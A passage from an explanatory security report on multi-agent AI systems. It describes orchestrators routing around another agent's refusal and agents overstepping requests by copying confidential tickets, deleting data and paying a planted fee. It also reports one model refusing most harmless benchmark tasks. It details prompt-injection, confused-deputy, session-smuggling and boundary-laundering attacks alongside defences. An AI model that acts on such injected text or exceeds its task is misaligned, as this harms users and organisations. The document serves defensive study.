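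Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual cases and don't say how common they were, but the cases still reveal a design flaw. A refusal stops only the agent that makes it. The orchestrator treats the refusal as another report of an unfinished task and looks for a way around it, as it would after a crash. A warning also has no effect if it appears only in a code comment and the reported status is "success".

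A company therefore can't show that its system is safe by testing each agent separately. It also needs to know what the orchestrator does after an agent refuses, and whether any other agent can still perform the refused action. Searching the logs with a second model may not reveal this. Triedman and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o mini, which missed so many cases that they used text searches and manual checks instead.

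### Models from 2026

In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models. They gave Magentic-One 14 tasks that require a change of plan partway through, for example because the default document reader is broken or a figure appears only on a web page. They paired these tasks with 14 attacker goals wherever the two were compatible and ran each pair five times, for a total of 820 attacks per model. The attacks succeeded 533 times with GPT-5.6 Sol (65%), 428 times with GPT-5.6 Terra (52%) and 409 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro (50%).

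These attackers had more power than Halden has. They controlled the file-reading agent and, for all but one goal, added their instruction to every reply it sent, so no honest agent could drop or reword it. The rates suggest that current orchestrators still follow instructions in other agents' reports, but they don't predict how often poisoned files or web pages would succeed, because those attacks give the attacker less control.

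With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system deleted a database collection in every trial where that was the attacker's goal, and in 83% of the relevant trials it ran a planted script that sent the user's files to an outside address. The only attack that always failed was one where the malicious agent skipped its task and reported that it was done. The orchestrator noticed the missing work when it read the agent's replies, but it usually obeyed instructions in those same replies.

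Mallick and colleagues also compared attacks through status reports with attacks through data in their own system. Its planner can't see the agents' ordinary results and revises the plan only when an agent reports a failure. In one version, agents wrote these failure reports in free text. With the two GPT models, an attacker who always reported failure succeeded about twice as often as one who always reported success and put the malicious instruction in the results. With DeepSeek, the two strategies did about equally well, partly because the planner often left the malicious agent out. On the whole, these findings support Triedman and colleagues' emphasis on metadata.

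An attacker who controls only content seems to do worse. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*'s tests on a six-agent system, attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and those that spread through the orchestrator 28%. The paper describes the orchestrator attacks as the most damaging per success, because one compromised agent makes the whole system fail.

### Weak readers and strong orchestrators

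Delegation can also hide evidence from the model that makes the decision. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. They put forged records beside a genuine one in a folder and asked a question that the genuine record answered. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

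In Claude Code, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, accepted a set of five forged documents in 1 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, and in 75 of 180 when it had to rely on Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, to read them. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol never accepted a forged note from a supposed senior archivist when it read the files itself, but accepted it in 44 of 180 trials when the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra read them. When the reader was the same model as the orchestrator, acceptances fell from 75 to 0 in Claude Code and from 44 to 1 in Codex.

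Haiku's reports help explain this. When Opus 5 opened the forged file itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time, but Haiku's reports mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus 5 still gave the false answer in 21 of those 96, so Haiku's omissions are only part of the explanation.

Whether a model accepts a false report also seems to depend on the sender's status. In a comparison using identical text, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and 46% when it arrived as a message from a peer.

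Wang and Mannby measured wrong answers rather than harmful actions, and they required the orchestrator to delegate. They state that strong orchestrators working alone made almost no errors, but that claim applies to only some of the forgeries. A simpler forged correction fooled GPT-5.6 Sol in 172 of 180 trials without delegation.

Explicit instructions planted in the files failed in every setting tested. In the paper by Mallick and colleagues, explicit instructions from another agent succeeded. The two papers used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but newer models may have learned to reject commands in files without learning to reject them from other agents.

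The purchasing company might save money on every request by using a cheap research agent under an expensive orchestrator, but the orchestrator can't check the certificate because it never receives it.

### ServiceNow's Now Assist

The same weakness exists in commercial software. Companies use ServiceNow's platform to handle support tickets and other internal records, which its Now Assist agents read and update. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, described an attack that used one of these agents to recruit another.

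Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises and summarises tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's.

From that account, the attacker filed a ticket whose description field contained instructions for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of a second, confidential ticket into the first, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this alone. When the administrator had the first agent process the attacker's ticket, the agents carried out the instructions. The attacker could then read the confidential text because he owned the ticket it had been copied into.

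By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. In this attack, that person was the administrator. ServiceNow's access rules had correctly prevented the attacker from opening the second ticket, but they allowed the copy because the agents made it with the administrator's privileges. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

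The agents could recruit each other because of three default settings:

- Both language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another.
- The platform put agents into the same team when a customer deployed them to the same channel.
- The platform marked each agent as discoverable when a customer published it.

An administrator could leave all three in place without realising that they let an agent that reads tickets call on one that edits records. The attack also required tools that act without asking the user to confirm. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

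ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. It updated its documentation but, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, had no plans to change the product. Costello agreed that there was no bug, but found it alarming that the attack was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025).

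ServiceNow has a point, since every component worked as designed and the administrator could have taken each action. But customers must then find and change the settings themselves. Microsoft, Salesforce and Upstash changed their products after EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and ContextCrush, whereas a Now Assist customer who waited for a patch would have stayed exposed. AppOmni describes a test by its own researcher, not an attack on a customer, and it sells a tool for monitoring these agents.

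### Five routes to escalation

A permission check can't explain what went wrong in the ServiceNow case, because the administrator had permission for everything. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on permissions. Let q be the user's request and T_q the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. An action τ by agent a is a privilege escalation if

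τ ∉ T_q

An action is either a tool call (a, t, args), in which agent a calls tool t with arguments args, or a message (a₁, a₂, msg), in which agent a₁ sends msg to agent a₂. The administrator had asked for work on one ticket, so reading and copying the confidential ticket were outside T_q, even though the administrator could have done both.

Because T_q includes the arguments, an attacker can escalate privileges without changing which tools the system calls. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL, a protected system that fixes the order of its tool calls before it reads outside text. A homeowner asked the system to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. The system made the calls in the planned order, but a line the attacker had inserted in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's.

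The definition works better for judging an attack afterwards than for stopping it, because T_q comes from a hypothetical oracle that knows exactly what the request requires. Real requests are often vague, and two sensible plans for the same request may contain different actions. Read strictly, the definition would also count a harmless extra search as an escalation.

Ji and colleagues go through each kind of input and action in their model and find five routes by which an attacker can cause an escalation:

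| Route | Where the attack enters | Example in the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A malicious user's request | An employee manipulates the assistant into showing contracts that the employee may not read |
| Indirect prompt injection | The result of a tool call | An invoice contains instructions, and the invoice plugin returns them with the other text |
| RAG poisoning | A text from the document store | The retriever returns a planted specification sheet |
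| Confused deputy | A message from another agent | The payment agent obeys a request that began in a supplier's file |
| Untrusted agent | A third-party agent's own actions | A supplier's agent calls a tool that its task doesn't need |

Real attacks often combine two of these. In Triedman and colleagues' file attack and in the ServiceNow test, hostile text entered through a tool result, and one agent then asked another to act on it.

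Ji and colleagues demonstrated the confused deputy attack in a simulated home. The user had installed a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, so it sent the request to all the other agents, and the trusted agent that controlled the lock opened the door. The attack also worked with a search agent without hidden instructions, after it read an instruction planted by an attacker. The researchers repeated the attack on other frameworks, including one in which agents message each other individually. They showed that the attack is possible but gave no success rates for these demonstrations.

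As in older computer systems, escalation can be horizontal, where an attacker reaches another user's data, or vertical, where the attacker gains a higher rank. One of Costello's tests copied another user's ticket, which is horizontal escalation, and another gave a malicious user the administrator role, which is vertical. Protecting only administrator roles would have stopped the second attack but not the first.

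### A fee for opening a certificate

The confused deputy attack could work in the purchasing assistant even if the employee never mentions money. Suppose an employee asks only whether Halden's cartridge meets the recycled-content rule. The file Halden uploaded as its certificate contains only a notice that the buyer must pay a release fee to open the document.

| Step | Action | In T_q? | Authority used |
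|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asks the research agent about the cartridge | Yes | Calling other agents |
| 2 | The research agent searches the document store | Yes | Reading the store |
| 3 | The research agent reports that an unpaid fee blocks the certificate | A report is, but not Halden's demand | Reporting to the orchestrator |
| 4 | The orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay the fee | No | Calling other agents |
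| 5 | The payment agent transfers €480 to Halden | No | Paying up to €5,000 without human approval |

Halden was an approved supplier and the amount was below the limit, so the payment agent had no obvious reason to reject the payment. The research agent reported what it found, and the orchestrator removed an obstacle. None of the three agents compared the payment with the employee's request.

AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools that the agents used. This would catch the fee, because the employee only asked a question but the log contains a payment. It would work less well if the employee had also asked the assistant to pay Halden's open invoice. A payment to Halden in the log would then be normal, and only the amount or an extra transfer would look wrong.

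### Agent session smuggling

In the attacks described so far, the outsider writes a text in advance and waits for an agent to read it. An attacker who runs a hostile agent can instead converse with the victim's agent. Companies can connect their agents to those of other organisations through Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to abuse these connections and named it agent session smuggling.

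The attack begins after the two agents have opened a session for some ordinary purpose. A2A sessions are stateful, so the agents remember their recent exchanges. The malicious agent hides instructions for the victim agent among normal requests and responses. Unlike a planted document, which is fixed once written, the malicious agent can build up to its goal over several messages and adapt to the victim's replies.

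Suppose the purchasing assistant asks Halden's sales agent for a delivery date. The sales agent replies with reasonable questions about quantity and address, then asks what rival suppliers charge so that it can match their prices. If the assistant answers from the confidential contracts, Halden learns its rivals' prices. The employee may see only the delivery date. To notice the leak, someone would have to read the messages between the agents.

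A hostile agent may not need a session to influence the host agent. In A2A, each agent publishes an agent card that describes its abilities and how to reach it, and the host agent uses these cards to plan its delegation. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates that if the software puts the card's text straight into the host model's input, the model can treat it as instructions. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference talk, identifies the same weakness in systems that add outside agents. The host reads the cards while choosing an agent, so a supplier's card could influence the purchasing assistant before the assistant gives that supplier's agent any work.

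## Limiting what delegated agents can do

Halden collected its €480 fee because the orchestrator could call the payment agent at any time, and the payment agent could pay any approved supplier up to €5,000. Neither power was necessary to answer a question about recycled plastic. A company can remove such powers with ordinary software, which still works when a supplier's notice has misled every model in the system. This takes five steps:

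1. **Separate reading from acting.** Agents that read supplier documents get no tools for paying, sending or deleting. Agents that have such tools receive short, fixed forms instead of supplier text.
2. **List the permitted handoffs.** For each kind of request, decide which agent may call which other agent, and block all other calls.
3. **Narrow the authority at each handoff.** The payment agent gets permission to pay one invoice, not all the rights of the employee who made the request.
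4. **Require approval for consequential actions.** The approver sees exactly what will happen.
5. **Log the whole chain.** An investigator can then trace any payment back to the request that caused it.

The first step is often the most work. The mail agent both reads strangers' messages and writes in the company's name, so the company would have to split it in two and decide what information one half may pass to the other. No single step is enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that a system needs a separate decision at each boundary, because permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to anyone.

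### ControlValve

In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found that having a model check whether each message between agents fits the user's task is an unreliable way to safeguard handoffs, even with advanced models. They built an alternative, ControlValve, which adapts control-flow integrity, an older software security technique that confines a program to paths a policy permits in advance.

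ControlValve first generates a graph of permitted control flow, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first may call the second. It also generates contextual rules for each agent call. It does this zero-shot, meaning without worked examples to copy. ControlValve then requires every run to follow both the graph and the rules. In simplified form, a run a₁ → a₂ → … → aₙ complies if, for every step i,

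(aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁) ∈ E and the rules for that call hold

where E is the set of arrows in the graph.

If an employee asks only about recycled content, the graph needs just two arrows, from the orchestrator to the research agent and back. If Halden's notice about a release fee then leads the orchestrator to call the payment agent, the call fails because the graph has no arrow for it. But if the employee has also asked the assistant to pay Halden's open invoice, that arrow exists, and only a rule can distinguish the invoice from the fee.

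The graph is more dependable than the rules because software can simply look up an arrow, while a person or model has to interpret a rule such as "pay only what the employee asked for". A company should rewrite any rule about money as an exact condition, such as a matching invoice number. It should also generate the graph before any agent reads outside text, or a supplier might be able to get an arrow added. If blocked calls suddenly increase, either an attack is under way or the graph lacks a handoff that employees need.

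Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems. Companies want an orchestrator that can find a way around an unreadable certificate, and Halden's attack exploits that ability. In their view, brittle definitions of what fits the task and checkers that see only part of the context make the conflict worse.

The toner example only partly supports them. If the certificate is a scanned image, the research agent may need help from an agent that turns images into text. The company can allow that connection in advance without also connecting the research agent to the payment agent. The conflict remains for obstacles that nobody foresaw, where a safe system has to stop and ask the employee. Tests of another defence, CaMeL, give some idea of how much this hinders the work.

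### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to separate trusted planning from untrusted data. It has three parts:

- **A privileged model** sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program for the whole task. It never sees what the tools return.
- **A quarantined model** reads outside text, for example to extract a figure from a certificate. It can't call tools.
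- **An interpreter** runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

For the original toner request, the program would get the recycled-content figure, pay the open invoice if the figure is at least 50%, then write to Halden. A notice in the certificate can't add another payment, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the certificate.

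CaMeL can also block some harmful uses of a permitted tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that allows outgoing email, where a planted instruction can still make an agent send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the message's content came from. The same paper warns that Python's flexibility makes it hard to guarantee how information flows through a plan, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

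Even if an agent's plan is fixed, an attacker can still change the values in it, as Ji and colleagues did when they swapped an ID in the smart home. A policy restricting the tool's arguments could prevent this, but the company has to write it.

### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when CaMeL agents call one another. They asked a system of three such agents, all running on GPT-5.2, to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

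The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the attacker's text as a trusted request and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the plans agents can write, any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

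Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for values that came from tools. The interpreter prevents any instruction from depending on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can write a plan such as "send the provided content to Julie", but it never sees the content. Each value carries a record of its origin, so a company's policies still apply after a handoff.

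The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, an adaptation of a standard set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks that divides the tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks for each model and set-up. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
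| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The researchers had not enabled any policies for tool arguments, so the protection came from separating plans from data. With no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for these attacks could still be as high as 0.4%, and an attacker who adapts to the system might do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that their interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. For example, it may label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined whether the program set it.

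### The cost of a fixed plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test about managing industrial equipment. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the strongest two. MultiAgentDojo measures usefulness less reliably because Fable 5 refused 52 of its 97 harmless tasks even without an attack, perhaps because the tasks resembled a security test.

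Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is incomplete, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already includes that step. Some agents also returned data for a nearby period or a different machine, and the fixed program used it without detecting the mismatch. In the purchasing assistant, the research agent might fail to find the new cartridge's certificate and return the old cartridge's instead.

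These results support Jha and colleagues' claim that a safer system gives up some usefulness. But stronger models lost less, probably because they write programs that anticipate more outcomes. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL made it less useful with no measured gain in security. The trade-off also depends on the request. A company could let its agents improvise when they only draft a report for an employee, and require a fixed plan whenever a request can lead to a payment or an outgoing message. It should then count how often employees have to finish such requests by hand.

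### Mandatory access control

CaMeL restricts what happens after the privileged model writes its plan. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which lets agents plan freely but checks what information led to each tool call. It is a form of mandatory access control, where no agent can override the central rules.

The company first labels its components. It marks each agent and document store as trusted or unfiltered. For each tool, it records what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether the output is trustworthy or private. During a request, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for every message, retrieval and tool call. Before a tool runs, the software compares the graph with a list of policies, each of which can allow the call, block it or ask the user. In plain words, the policy against poisoned documents is:

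**Deny** if there is a path from an unfiltered document store to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low".

A similar policy covers paths that begin with an unfiltered agent. It blocks the confused deputy attack in which a third-party search agent asked the trusted lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent can block this request based on the path from the search agent to the lock, without interpreting the search agent's message.

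SEAgent starts a new graph for each request. When it retrieves an item from an earlier request, it also restores the record of where that item came from, so an attacker can't hide the item's origin by waiting for a later request.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to 0% on AgentDojo, the single-agent test that MultiAgentDojo adapts. It also stopped every attack in an extended version of another benchmark, where poisoned retrieval had succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against an unprotected agent. These results depend on correct labels. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people correct them.

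The evidence on usefulness is weaker. The researchers measured usefulness on different tasks from those in the attack tests. They condensed each single-agent task into one request, and SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of these tasks. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks with one tool and with three or more, but fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on tasks with two. In the multi-agent tests, SEAgent completed more tasks than an unprotected system, but the researchers had skipped the labels and policy enforcement, so these tests don't show how the policies would affect usefulness. They tested the confused deputy defence only in a case study.

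This policy could block legitimate work by the purchasing assistant. The assistant's document store is unfiltered because suppliers upload files to it, and its payment tool is highly sensitive. If an employee asks the assistant to check a certificate and then pay an invoice, the policy would deny the payment because it follows a path from the store to the payment tool. Labelling the store as trusted would fix this but would also let Halden's instructions through. Changing the policy from "deny" to "ask" is more sensible if employees have time to answer.

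SEAgent also allows any action that no policy matches. This default is convenient but conflicts with least privilege, because a tool that somebody forgot to label may have no protection. The company should add a final rule that denies sensitive actions by default, and search the log for payments or deletions that matched no policy.

### One token for every agent

A graph of permitted calls does not protect a system if an agent can bypass it. If the research agent holds a credential that the payment service accepts, an attacker who controls that agent may be able to call the service directly, without going through the payment agent. Each agent's credentials should therefore give access only to what is required for its current task.

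Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person without knowing the person's password. The program presents a token, a digital pass with certain permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that using unmodified OAuth for agents leads companies to reuse the employee's token or issue broad, permanent keys. Both practices make it impossible to hold the right party accountable.

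Suppose the orchestrator passes the employee's token to every agent. The payment service then receives a request with the employee's name and a valid permission to pay, but nothing to show that the research agent made the request after reading Halden's file. Like Hardy's compiler, the research agent has become a confused deputy, because it holds payment authority it was never supposed to use and follows instructions in a supplier's text.

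### Exchanging tokens

OAuth token exchange lets a program swap a broad token for a narrower one. *RFC 8693*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues that defines it, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. In impersonation, the service can't tell an agent apart from the employee it represents. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the agent and the employee it represents.

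For a payment, the exchange could work like this:

1. The payment agent sends an authorization server two tokens, one for the employee and one for itself.
2. It specifies where it will use the new token (the audience) and what it wants to do there (the scope).
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy, and then either refuses or issues a new token.
4. The payment service checks the new token's audience, scope and expiry time, and the two identities in it.

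*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens with both identities because they create a clear record from the first step. The tokens can also expire quickly, and one example in the standard lasts one minute.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange records who delegated to whom but doesn't automatically reduce permissions at each handoff. The company has to program the authorization server to reduce them. A token may also allow two actions that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as reading confidential documents and sending email. To block the combination, the system must keep track of what the agent has already done.

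If one agent delegates to another, the token can also list the earlier agents. Under the standard, this list is for information, and the receiving service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current agent. The payment service therefore can't use the list to reject payments that began with an outside supplier's agent. The company would have to apply such a rule elsewhere, for example when the authorization server issues the token.

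The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* argues that an attacker with several genuine tokens could combine their histories into a chain that never happened, because RFC 8693 doesn't require a separate signature for each step. Issuers typically sign the token as a whole, so the attack would presumably require a server that accepts pieces of different chains. Until there is a common solution, a company should keep its own record of each token exchange.

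Cancelling a request can also be difficult. Revoking the employee's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens the server issued from it. Short expiry times limit how long those tokens keep working. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may continue after its orchestrator has changed the plan, and that a retry can repeat an action whose first outcome is unknown. To prevent duplicate payments, the payment service should refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

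A company can easily test whether it has separated the research and payment roles by presenting the research agent's token to the payment service. If the service accepts the token, the roles are not separate, even if the company's diagrams show that they are.

### What a signature proves

Besides using tokens to limit what agents can do, a system can use signatures to protect the messages they send. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes that two agents verify each other's identity before they exchange messages, and that they sign the messages so that the contents stay intact as they pass through several other agents.

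A valid signature shows that whoever holds the agent's private key signed the message, and that nobody has altered it since. This prevents an outsider from posing as the orchestrator, or an intermediate agent from changing a payment amount. The software also needs to reject old messages, or an attacker could resend a genuine payment instruction.

A signature does not show that the message is true or that the employee wanted the action. When the research agent reports that the certificate requires a €480 fee, it signs the report with its own key. The orchestrator then signs an instruction to pay. Halden wrote the text that misled the research agent but never impersonated either agent or changed a message, so both signatures are valid.

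Wang and Mannby found that models trust sub-agents' reports, and signatures could increase that trust. If developers tell an agent to trust signed messages, Halden's claim gains credibility when the research agent signs it. It would be better to sign the report together with a list of its sources, compiled by ordinary software rather than by the model.

Signing requires the company to issue, replace and revoke keys. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are also larger. One such scheme uses 2,420 to 4,627 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for a common current scheme. The extra size matters more for drones with poor connections than for a purchasing department.

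### A log that connects the steps

Budzyn and colleagues distinguish monitoring that records prompts, messages and tool calls from monitoring that records what happens on the computer, such as file access and network connections. Unless a company links the two sets of records, an investigator who finds a suspicious action can't tell whether a legitimate request, an attacker's text or a model's mistake caused it.

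Every request should have an identifier that the software copies into each message, token exchange and tool call. The log should also include refusals, because an orchestrator may look for another agent after one refuses. The log will contain confidential prices and perhaps personal data, so the company has to protect it and decide how long to keep it. Agents must not be able to edit it.

Staff can test the log by choosing ten payments each month and tracing each one back to an employee's original request. If they can't trace a payment, an agent may have acted through a route that the company doesn't monitor.

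### Approving consequential actions

Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a person's explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive action or expands what an agent may do. They distinguish this from information that may influence a decision but doesn't authorize anything. Halden's certificate can supply a figure, but it can't authorize a payment, even if it contains a statement that the payment is authorized.

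The approval has to apply to one exact action. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that attaches the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches this description. For a payment, the employee should see the payee, account number, amount, invoice number and sources of the evidence. If any of these change, or the payment waits too long in a queue, the approval should no longer count.

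Approvals take up employees' time, and people who approve hundreds of routine payments may stop reading the requests. SEAgent reduces the number of requests by letting users choose "always allow this pattern". This could be dangerous for payments, because an exception that an employee creates for one honest supplier might also allow a payment prompted by another supplier's poisoned document.

Halden could also get around an amount threshold by demanding €480 many times. A better policy requires approval for new payees, changed account numbers and payments that take a supplier's total above a limit. Security staff can check whether approvals work by occasionally inserting a test payment with the wrong account number. If employees approve most of these, or routinely respond within a second or two, the approval step provides little protection.

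### One payment from request to transfer

Take the employee's original toner request, and suppose staff have already matched invoice H-207, for €1,940, to an order and entered it in the ledger. The invoice-reading plugin therefore has no role in this request. This is the graph of permitted calls, with the credential for each one:

| Permitted handoff | Condition | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Employee → orchestrator | The employee has logged in | Employee's token, valid only for the assistant |
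| Orchestrator → research agent | The question concerns this cartridge | Token for the employee and research agent: read toner documents for five minutes |
| Research agent → orchestrator | The reply is a form with a percentage, a yes or no, and the sources | No new authority |
| Orchestrator → payment agent | The form contains "yes", and this is the first payment for the request | Token for the employee and payment agent: pay H-207, €1,940, once, within five minutes |
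| Payment agent → payment service | The account number comes from the supplier register, and the employee has approved the details | The same payment token |
| Orchestrator → mail agent | The payment has gone through | Token for the employee and mail agent: send the standard reorder message to Halden's registered address |

The payment token names the employee as the person represented, the payment agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier actor. The research agent isn't listed because it supplied information but delegated nothing. OAuth lets each service define what its scopes mean, so the payment service itself has to enforce the invoice number, the amount and the limit of one payment.

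Halden could now try several attacks:

| What Halden tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| A notice in the certificate demands a €480 release fee | The research agent's form has no field for it. If the demand reached the payment agent anyway, the payment service would refuse, because the token covers only H-207 |
| A hidden instruction tells the research agent to make a payment itself | The graph has no such handoff, and the payment service doesn't accept the research agent's token |
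| The invoice contains a different account number | The payment service uses the number in the supplier register |
| A hidden instruction asks for rival suppliers' prices by email | The mail agent can send only the standard reorder message |
| The specification sheet gives 80% recycled content instead of the true 30% | The payment goes through |

In the last case, the false figure makes the employee's condition true, so Halden doesn't need to change the plan. Every call is in the graph, the invoice is genuine, and all tokens and signatures are valid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it branch steering when outside data determines which part of an existing plan runs, and Multi-CaMeL allows this by design.

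The approval screen is the last chance to stop the payment. The payee, account and amount are all correct, so seeing only those details gives the employee no reason to question it. If the screen also shows that the 80% figure comes only from Halden, the employee has a reason to look up the certificate in the laboratory's own register before approving.

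## How a malicious plugin gets in and what it can do

The toner payment didn't involve the invoice-reading plugin, because staff had already entered the invoice in the ledger. For most invoices, the assistant would call the plugin first. The plugin's publisher can therefore run code on the company's server, which Halden can't do. The graph of permitted calls limits the calls agents can make to one another, but code on the server may be able to open files and network connections without calling any agent.

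Even if the publisher is honest, an attacker can imitate it, steal its account or change something that the plugin downloads. The kind of plugin partly determines which of these attacks work and what the company can see afterwards.

### MCP servers, skills and bundles

An MCP server is a running program that gives the agent a list of the tools it offers, with each tool's name, description and inputs. The invoice reader might need only one tool if it were built as an MCP server.

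A skill is a folder that contains a text file called SKILL.md and may also include scripts and reference documents (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*). At first the agent sees only the skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when a task seems to need them, and opens the other files later if necessary. As a skill, the invoice reader would be a page of advice on finding the total on an invoice, perhaps with a script that extracts text from PDFs.

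A bundle packages skills and MCP servers together. In August 2026, several companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for bundles. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a folder with a short manifest, one fixed place for skills and another for MCP server settings. The folder can also hold files specific to one client, the program that runs the agent. These may include hooks, commands that the client runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session.

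The format leaves installation, updates, permissions and checks on the publisher's identity to each client. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting the format at launch. A company that has reviewed a bundle in one of these clients therefore can't assume another will restrict it in the same way.

| Kind | What it contains | When it takes effect | What a defender can observe |
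|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Program code and descriptions of its tools | The client reads the descriptions when it connects. Tool code runs when the agent calls it, but a server on the company's own machine can run other code as soon as it starts | The inputs and result of each call |
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes with scripts and documents | The name and description load first, and the rest loads when the agent considers it relevant | The text before use, the moment it loads and the agent's later tool calls |
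| Bundle | Skills, MCP server settings or both, and sometimes hooks | Each part takes effect in its own way | The manifest, and whatever each part reveals |

Noma Security considers skills much harder to investigate than MCP servers, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). Noma argues that a log can show that a skill loaded and that the agent later deleted a file, but not which instruction, if any, caused the deletion.

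Noma is right about this gap but overstates the contrast, because an MCP server could return the correct total for an invoice while sending a copy to a stranger, and the log of tool calls would look normal. To detect this, the company would have to monitor the server's file access and network connections, which it can't do if the server runs on the publisher's computers.

Noma also examined hundreds of popular plugins. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026), 76% of the MCP servers in company systems had high-risk capabilities, and 62% of popular skills had at least one risky characteristic. These figures describe what the plugins could do, so they can include plugins that aren't malicious. For example, a legitimate invoice reader that writes to the ledger would count as risky because it can change data.

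### Getting found and chosen

The easiest way to get a malicious plugin installed is to give it a lookalike name. If the company wants a plugin called Invoice Reader, an attacker can publish one called Invoice Reader Pro or use a common misspelling. Mondoo reports that one actor, who mass-produced imitations of well-known brands, was behind 54% of the malicious skills confirmed in a February 2026 study.

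A lookalike only helps the attacker if someone finds it. Saha and colleagues tested whether small changes to a skill's text would make it more visible. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, 20 from each of five categories, such as email and tax. They added 20 fragments of words to the end of each SKILL.md, chosen to bring the file's embedding closer to that of a search for the category.

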